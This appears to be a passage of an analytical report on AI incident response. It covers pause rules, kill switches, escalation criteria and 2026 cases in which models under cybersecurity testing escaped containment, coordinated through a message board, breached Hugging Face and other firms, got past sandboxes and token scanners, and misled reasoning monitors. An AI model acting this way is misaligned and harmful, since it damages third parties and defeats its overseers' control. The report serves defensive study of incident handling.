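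Numerical thresholds can make grades more consistent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points to EU rules for banks and other financial firms, whose thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. But an analyst knows almost none of these figures in the first ten minutes. A cautious analyst would grade the incident by the worst outcome the evidence can't yet rule out and lower the grade later. This only works if people do lower it, because grades don't help a company tell incidents apart if every incident is graded high.

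AI incidents have no common severity scale. The US agencies tell developers to set severity scores in advance, but list the scores as an area for future work. For now, outsiders cannot reliably compare one company's "severity 2" with another's.

### Who takes charge and who can stop the system

Microsoft wants one incident commander, who takes advice from the experts and decides but need not be the leading technical expert. Without one, two teams may each assume that the other is in charge. OpenAI could face this problem because it keeps a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents. A model that breaks into another company's computers could fall under both plans, and the published outline does not specify who would then lead.

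In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart, the commander is accountable for declaring an incident, engineers for the technical investigation, and legal staff for external communications. The commander must also consult legal staff before taking a model offline. That is reasonable during office hours, but at night a lawyer who doesn't answer the phone can hold up the shutdown. The phone company would do better to let the duty manager act first and inform the lawyers afterwards.

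The person with authority also needs a working switch. As a useful minimum, Microsoft says staff should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't know its cause. It also recommends at least one tabletop exercise a year, in which people talk through what they would do in an AI scenario. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but not that the switch is broken, so a company should sometimes switch off a real system too.

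### Containment before investigation

Microsoft's advice to put containment first suits AI incidents, since investigators may never find a single cause. If the phone company's agent normally issued 20 credits an hour and was now issuing 80, with each of the extra 60 worth $50, the fraud would cost $3,000 an hour. The engineers found the cause on Sunday afternoon, about twelve hours after the warning, so waiting for them would have cost about $36,000.

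Containment can destroy evidence or cut off customers who need the agent. A narrow measure reduces both problems. For example, disabling one function leaves the rest of the agent working and its records in place, whereas wiping and restarting a server may erase those records.

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, explains that monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before a monitor identifies a concern. When OpenAI stops a conversation, the customer's software should keep the records and send no further actions. A person should then compare what the agent did with the intended work. OpenAI also warns customers not to retry the blocked task automatically. Software often repeats failed requests, which here would restart the work that the monitor had just stopped.

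### Investigation, recovery and review

Engineers investigate the cause, the extent of the damage and whether similar attacks are under way. A common mistake is to stop at the first fix that appears to work. At the phone company, a filter for the pasted paragraph would have stopped Sunday's attack, but an attacker could have evaded it by Tuesday by rewording the paragraph. Microsoft considers blocklists useful for the first few hours but a losing strategy after that.

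Recovery includes repairing the system, getting approval to restart it and monitoring it afterwards. Microsoft wants explicit criteria for ending each monitoring period, because otherwise monitoring tends to stop when people lose interest. Long incidents also wear out the responders, some of whom may spend days reading violent or abusive material. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and planning breaks, and accepts that this leaves fewer people available at any one time.

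The final review should produce a list of changes, each with an owner and a deadline. The three frameworks differ most in how much they commit a company to at each step.

| Step | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft | OpenAI's published outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Performance, safety, fairness and security monitoring, plus reports from staff, users and suppliers | Unusual outputs, shifts in classifier confidence and surges in user reports | Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press |
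| Severity | Severity, spread, legal exposure and effect on customers or patients | Use of the system, people affected and type of content, alongside technical measures | A procedure exists, but the outline gives no levels |
| Lead | Incident commander | Incident commander | Response teams, with no named lead |
| Containment | Disable tools, restore an earlier model, limit or block inputs, or add human approval | At least one action possible within 60 minutes | Response teams act "if necessary" |
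| Recovery | Retrain or patch, then test before the model returns | Three stages, with a watch period after each | Longer-term fixes once the investigation ends |
| Review | Blameless review, with owners and deadlines | Learn from each incident and rehearse new scenarios | A retrospective "if needed" |

The Coalition for Secure AI gives the clearest account of who does what, and Microsoft is clearest about response times. OpenAI's outline covers the same steps, but readers could not use it to check whether the company had handled a particular incident properly. OpenAI's published rules for stopping models during its own research are much firmer.

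### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 18 August 2026 post on pacing model development describes how staff must respond when a monitor detects a model doing something alarming. Inexpensive automated checks cover all the activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough ones. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

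The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra after 7 August.

This rule is strong because it leads to a pause when the teams are unsure what an alert means. If they had to prove that the alert was real, a model could keep running because its behaviour was hard to interpret, and the most capable models are likely to be the hardest to interpret. However, OpenAI did not explain whether one team can order a pause when the other two think the alert is false. The research team should not be able to block a pause, because it has the most to lose from one.

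In November, OpenAI added a faster way to carry out an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each job needs permission whenever it asks the model for more output, and Control Room withdraws that permission. This takes time to have effect because the computers briefly store recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose permission by default. A fault could therefore interrupt a lot of harmless research, but the opposite design would let a model keep running when Control Room failed.

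Some stops don't wait for people. 凤凰网 reports that monitors can pause a job directly if the risk is high enough, and 日本時事新聞 that a research job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. When people do have to judge the alert, the targets allow this much time:

30 minutes to issue the alert + 30 minutes to judge it + 35 seconds to halt output = 60 minutes 35 seconds

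During the longest delay, an agent that took one action every five seconds could take 727 actions, seven of them in the 35 seconds the halt takes. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate, but this would shorten the delay by less than 1%. Faster alerts and human decisions would shorten it much more.

The clock starts when the monitoring system surfaces a concern, so the total excludes any time the model spends misbehaving before then. If the monitor misses the behaviour, the clock never starts. The total also excludes any delay if the teams reach their deadline and nobody gives the order. Control Room stops the model's output, but a program the model has already launched on another computer might keep running. The 35-second figure applies only to research, and OpenAI has separate procedures for the services its customers use.

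Above all, the total assumes that everything works. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The whole incident lasted about 2 hours 48 minutes, although detection was well within OpenAI's target time.

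If the August rule applied to this alert, the teams should have paused the run within half an hour of the page, whether or not the automatic shutdown worked. OpenAI described Control Room about seven weeks later. A more reliable switch should help, but someone also has to check that the model has stopped. A company could require whoever acknowledges an alert to confirm this before closing it.

### What false alarms and late stops cost

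OpenAI roughly estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing costs of the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computing used to run a model and produce its output.

The 20% figure applies only to the inference OpenAI monitors. If it monitored a quarter of its inference, the overhead would be 5% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has not disclosed the share it monitors and will not pass the cost on to customers. A company selling an agent at a thin profit would find a 20% surcharge harder to absorb and might check only the actions that can do serious damage.

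An unnecessary pause also wastes time and may leave expensive computers idle, although other models may be able to use most of them. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other models received about 85% of the freed computing power, increasing their allocation by 17.2%. Together these figures imply that the total in use fell by only about 2%, even though OpenAI lost time on Astra. A sudden pause at night would leave less opportunity to reassign computers, but it might last only an hour.

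The formula for the analyst's phone call also applies to pauses. If stopping too late would be a hundred times as harmful as pausing unnecessarily, the teams should pause whenever the chance of a real violation exceeds about 1%. If half an hour of checking lowers that chance from 10% to 2%, the alert is probably false, but they should still pause. OpenAI's demand for a conclusive finding makes sense for a model that can break into other companies' systems. For a small shop whose agent recommends shoes, the ratio is much lower, and the shop could reasonably let the agent run.

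The bigger danger from false alarms is their effect on the people who answer them. A monitor that wrongly flags one task in 10,000 and checks a million tasks a week, five of which involve real violations, would produce 100 false alerts a week and at most five real ones. If each false alert took the full 30 minutes, every team would spend 50 hours a week on them. After a month of this, staff might start declaring alerts false after a glance, which would make the rule useless. OpenAI's slower automated checks should remove many false alerts before anyone is paged, but they could also discard some real ones, so the company needs to test the checks with staged violations.

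Together, these drawbacks are worth accepting for a developer of the most capable models. The developer can resume research after losing hours to an unnecessary pause, but stopping too late may cause another company to lose data irreversibly.

### When an event should go beyond the company

Some events are too serious for a company to handle alone. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if others should receive information or support, and "discard" if no international response is needed, although the company may still have a lot of work to do.

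In an invented case, a developer's monitor shows at 9:00 on a Tuesday that an agent under test has used a password left in a file to log in to a server holding the company's model weights. The server is in a rented data centre abroad. Staff stop the agent, and it stays stopped. They can see that it listed the files, but not whether it copied any. The table shows how the criteria apply at 9:30.

| Criterion | Question | Answer at 9:30 |
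|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the event? | Yes, the login records identify the agent |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, as some do for military uses? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did weights leave the company, or did the developer lose control? | Not as far as anyone knows |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, another agent used the same password two weeks ago, so staff assess both events together |
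| 5. Harm | Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | No harm found |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? | No, the company controls the server |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None found |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that affects others? | Yes, other developers rent the same service with the same default settings |

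The outcome is "alert" because of the near miss. At 15:00, network records show that a full copy of the weights went to an outside address before staff stopped the agent. The third criterion now applies, so the outcome changes to "escalate", although nobody has been hurt and nobody has misused the copy.

Gomez and colleagues argue that acting before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Stolen weights fit this description well. The developer cannot recall the copy or see how it is used, so the developer may have no evidence of harm until the harm occurs. The precedent comes from public health, where countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting to see whether it spreads.

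The fictional developer lost five and a half hours because its records were incomplete. Gomez and colleagues identify this as a general weakness, since a criterion is useless if nobody has the information to apply it. One remedy would be for the company to assume the weights were stolen whenever a known intruder has reached them and it can't rule out theft. This would produce more false alarms, but they would probably be worth accepting for the reasons given above.

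Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents and graded five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. At its peak, one wave of non-consensual deepfakes produced about 6,700 images an hour, none of which would have reached level 4 alone. The fourth criterion let the researchers assess the images together, and they graded the case as "escalate" even though they found that it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. The scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity and no way to add up moderate harm across categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on judgment that the scale does not capture.

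The same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, so the test is better at revealing weak points than at estimating how often the criteria would miss something. The most serious weak point is harm with no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this counted as an incident, there would be a new one every week, but otherwise nobody would ever escalate it.

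Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI developers follow the practice of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would escalate when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changed abnormally. The phone company's monitor already works this way, since it reacted when credits reached four times the usual rate. The company has to be careful about how it sets the usual rate. If the monitor recalculated that rate every week, an attacker who increased the fraud slowly enough would never trigger the monitor.

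## When a pre-release test caused a breach at another company

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after an incident in which its staff received a warning two weeks before the damage but let the test continue. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

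Almost everything known about who saw which warning comes from OpenAI. Three outside researchers spent six days at its offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), but they studied what the agents did, and OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope. The company's account is believable where it admits mistakes, since it had little reason to invent them, but no outside party has checked it for omissions.

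### Why the test ran with fewer safeguards

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

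OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, which were missing from the test. The classifiers were missing too, so containment and monitoring were the only safeguards left. OpenAI used monitors that read models' reasoning, among the best available, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

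### Decisions from May to July

In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some of the agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report does not identify the team or describe any decision that followed. The team's observations did not reach the leaders who would handle the next incident.

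On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a systematic scan of the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity caused the server to fail. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. CyberScoop, a security news site, points out that OpenAI took these steps only after the service failed. If the server had handled the traffic, the compromise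 might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The team spent 5 and 6 July closing the routes it had found and restricting what agents could ask the server to do. It also told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. It did not know which model had powered the agents, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report records no check at that point on whether OpenAI's tests could be the source.

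The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. It concerned unusual use of credentials connected with the internal server, and nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes later. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. A pause within 30 minutes, which OpenAI's rule now requires for the most serious alerts, would have come about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

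The delay between the June alert and the first stops was:

3 days (27 to 30 June) + 19 days (to 19 July) = 22 days

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on the fourteenth of those days.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and blocked the evaluation from running again. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports a ten-day delay in notifying Hugging Face, but by the dates in OpenAI's report it was nine days.

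Stopping all use of the research models took even longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that model family, but six days later they found another version still in use and shut it down too.

All three alerts arrived on a weekend, and the July alert that followed the server failure came during the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI does not blame thin staffing, but a company that runs tests through the weekend needs someone on duty with the authority to stop them and enough context to know when. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from its own response and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

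### Why the warnings did not add up

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though an internal team had seen an agent using it in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI "knew in late May", which was true of that team but not of the leaders who could have acted on the information.

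The June alert makes this harder to excuse as a failure of communication between departments. The responders who investigated the alert had found the message board themselves, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board. The information had been lost within the group whose job was to use it. A short written record of the June decision, with the reasons for letting the run continue, might have made the July team look again.

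How staff classified the problem probably contributed. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. The events of 5 July looked like a compromised server to a security engineer, and the team handled that competently. Someone who studies model behaviour might have noticed that the same models had repeatedly worked around restrictions and would probably try again. Rebuilding the server deleted the agents' messages but did not change that tendency.

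OpenAI resumed testing because it had repaired the infrastructure, but it had not established that the models would stay inside it. The technical report does not name anyone who approved the restart. OpenAI later promised changes, including clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The restart on 7 July was probably a worse mistake than the decision to continue on 27 June. If the on-call staff had stopped the run in June and the company had then made the same kind of repair, the models would probably have found another way out, as they did within about a day of the July restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if it had also led someone to connect the June alert with what the team had seen in May.

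### How much clearer the signals look now

Knowing the outcome makes every early sign in the timeline look more alarming. The table uses the technical report to separate what staff knew when they made each decision from what investigators established later.

| Decision | What staff knew | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: no known escalation | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had reached the internet | Agents in separate runs were teaching one another how to get online |
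| 27 June: the run continues | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the network and using a server to communicate and move around | Agents had gained administrator access to that server the day before |
| 5–7 July: repair and resume | Someone had taken administrator-level control of the server during the tests | The software had other unknown flaws that the models could use |
| 17 July: OpenAI asks about its own data | An unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face | The system was OpenAI's |

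Hindsight most affects how we judge the May observation. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so the team had no precedent for where this might lead. The team was also looking at a small part of an enormous amount of activity. Investigators later searched millions of runs, but they knew what to look for. It would be unfair to expect the team to have predicted a breach at another company, but it could have told someone that the isolation was not working.

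The June decision has a reasonable defence too. ExploitGym instructs models to attack software, so a scan that would be alarming on an office network could look like part of the exercise. The technical report doesn't say how many other alerts staff handled that month, so it is hard to judge how much this one stood out.

But besides the scan, the responders knew that the agents were communicating, even though OpenAI had designed the test to keep them apart. This was evidence that containment had failed, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Because a breach does so much more harm than an unnecessary stop, even a small chance of preventing a breach justified stopping. OpenAI's July pause suggests that the delay would have been short, since evaluations were running again two days after the incident opened. It is difficult to see how the risk could have seemed low enough to continue without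 at least asking someone more senior.

By 5 July, recognizing the danger required very little hindsight. Staff had confirmed a serious compromise of a server used by agents that were being tested on their ability to compromise software. Staff could not have known about the remaining flaws, but the agents had just exploited a previously unknown flaw, which was a good reason to expect more.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have". The stronger wording is right for June and July. Outside security specialists were harsher. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) quotes IANS faculty member Jessica Hebenstreit, who thought the details cast OpenAI "in a worse light" and exposed many missing controls.

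Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its new defences. The company believes that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June alert had given staff 14 days to act.

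### The scale of the harm

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the period they studied, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

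The customer data they reached was much more limited. Axios' *Scoop*, citing Hugging Face's technical report, writes that the only customer assets involved were solutions to cybersecurity challenges, held in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They also entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal's own platform was not compromised.

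The agents could have done far more damage with the access they had. Their credentials gave them access to Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and source code, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines whether or not anyone had misused them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to one part of it.

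Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's response to the breach, which began with a test that OpenAI ran with safeguards turned off. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

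### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It began on Thursday 23 July and the same day found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. It immediately stopped all cyber evaluations, before confirming that anything serious had happened. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in which models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

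Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it.

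Anthropic stopped its tests much faster than OpenAI once it had found a problem, but it was worse at detecting one. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither of the first two organizations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic notified the victims on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, which is a long time to leave a company unaware that someone has its passwords, even over a weekend.

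In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases as serious. Without the outside review, the January incident might have gone unnoticed, although the wider search also found it.

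Anthropic reports that the runs behind the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alert could have interrupted them. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had largely missed tests run by outside firms.

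One model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic at first found this encouraging, but when it reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

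That tendency can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor designed to review reasoning after the fact, and it missed the malicious software incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its own actions also needs other evidence, such as the network records.

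### What Meta disclosed

On 6 August, Meta became the third developer to disclose such an incident. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was again running the test and that a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it made changes to the victim's internal systems. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) notes that the announcement came one day after Meta launched its first coding agent.

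Meta disclosed much less than the other two companies. In the statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta explained how the model got online and compared the incident with those at other developers, but did not make clear who noticed the breach, how long the model had been active or what made it stop. Meta was still investigating at the time.

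Irregular was involved in both cases, so the escalation path should have included its other clients. When a testing firm learns that one environment was open to the internet, every developer using a similar environment has reason to pause and check its own. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, ten days before Meta's announcement. If Irregular did not already know about the problem, it should have warned everyone whose models it was testing as soon as it received that notice.

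## How incidents halt releases and change later tests

A developer that learns its test environment was open to the internet has to stop the affected work and later decide what evidence is enough to restart it. The restart decision is itself a release gate, and reviewers need an account of the incident from responders to make it well. Responders can't act quickly unless reviewers have already told them what the original approval depended on.

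### What reviewers and responders need from each other

The phone company's head of security had read the test record, so she knew which tricks had worked on the agent before the engineers' fixes, but the analyst on duty five weeks later did not know this. With a list of known weaknesses, including those the company had decided to accept, the analyst would have known what to look for in the twenty conversations. A similar list might have helped OpenAI's responders in June by reminding them that ExploitGym ran without classifiers or reasoning monitors. They might then have realized that a network scan meant the main remaining safeguard was failing.

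Responders also need to know when an approval lapses. If they have the head of security's conditions in writing, the duty manager can switch off the agent as soon as a condition is no longer met, without first proving that the company has lost money.

Alert limits also save time. Suppose the agent normally issues 20 credits an hour, and the reviewers set software to disable credits at 60. With the agent issuing 80 an hour, the software would have disabled credits at 2:10, rather than the manager doing it at 2:31. At $3,000 an hour, that would have saved about $1,050. If the reviewers set the limit too low, every billing error will cut off customers. They can't know the normal rate before launch, which is another reason to start with a small group.

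Finally, the responders need a rollback that somebody has tested. Otherwise, the engineers may discover during an incident that the old version can't read the new account records. A rollback also brings back the old version's weaknesses, so it would not have stopped the fraud if the pasted paragraph had worked on that version too.

After the incident, the responders should give the reviewers the attack itself, so that it can become a test, and a record of which safeguards worked and how quickly. This should also change the reviewers' estimate of the risk. Suppose the head of security had thought that attacks like this would probably succeed about once a year, but allowed a one-in-five chance that the true rate was ten a year. The chance of at least one success in five weeks is

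1 − e^(−yearly rate × 5/52)

The probability of the incident is about 9% at a rate of one a year and 62% at ten a year. Since the incident is nearly seven times as likely at the higher rate, the probability that the higher rate is correct should rise from 20% to about 63%. The agent was serving only 5% of the company's customers at the time, so a full launch could attract even more attacks.

Sometimes the responders should also ask to hold other products. If the company is about to launch a second agent that relies on the same fraud classifier, that launch should wait until someone knows why the classifier missed the paragraph.

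### How an incident becomes a test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents that occurred after staff began using, under monitoring, a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions called for submitting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted the results on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password for software, so the model split the token into two pieces and put them back together when its program ran.

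OpenAI's existing tests had not covered behaviour like this. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into adversarial tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews all the steps of a job together, since each can look acceptable on its own. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations with the new safeguards on, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. However, the model may not misbehave in the same way during a replay, so the monitor may have nothing to catch.

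The July breach gave OpenAI material for another test. Its investigators identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some looked for answers in other people's systems.

OpenAI therefore used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build honeypots, which test whether a model will take bait and try to break into the security infrastructure around it instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference. The result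 is good evidence that the two models behave differently under this particular temptation.

The 56% figure comes from tests that imitated a benchmark instructing the model to develop attacks, with safeguards that could observe but not intervene, so it does not describe ordinary use. If ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software reduced the rate by more than a hundredfold, as they can in ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol would go for the bait in fewer than 0.6% of tests. Most customers' tasks would also contain much less that could serve as bait.

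Astra's clean result is also limited, because the September post does not give the number of tests. By the 3/n rule, 100 clean tests would leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and 1,000 would leave 0.3%. Astra may also have recognized the bait as a test. It exceeded its permissions in some of the AI Security Institute's simulations, where the incentive to do so was different.

A test with one agent and no message board would also miss an important part of the July attack. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if someone with authority had approved the attack. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted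 roll out* that his group's research shows tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its training

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on any research job that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. Reviewing each job was sensible because a single approval would have let the riskiest jobs resume along with the safest.

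OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety. The pause had more than one cause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, and its August post also cites the early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability.

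OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August, it wanted smaller runs and evaluations to show how the model behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was more evidence of alignment (the model doing what people intend). It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The 1 September announcement includes alignment results for Astra, but not what the smaller runs had shown about whether the large one was safe to restart.

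One of the August requirements was that breaking into a single job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent was training on a search task with its web traffic supposed to go to a stored offline copy of the web. The agent reached a public chatbot through what appears to have been a single gap, in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into addresses.

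Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it did more than stop that one run. The safety case relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the model was able to reach the internet.

Writing down the assumption made it clear exactly which part of the argument had failed. Any other run that relied on the same network controls had the same weakness. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red teaming. The pause ended on 1 October.

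Three weeks later, OpenAI described its new containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training and evaluation now take place offline, and OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine a program), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, attributes the September escape to a configuration error.

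| What stopped | Trigger | Condition for restart | Restart | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | More secure, red-teamed environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks | Not named in the August or September posts |
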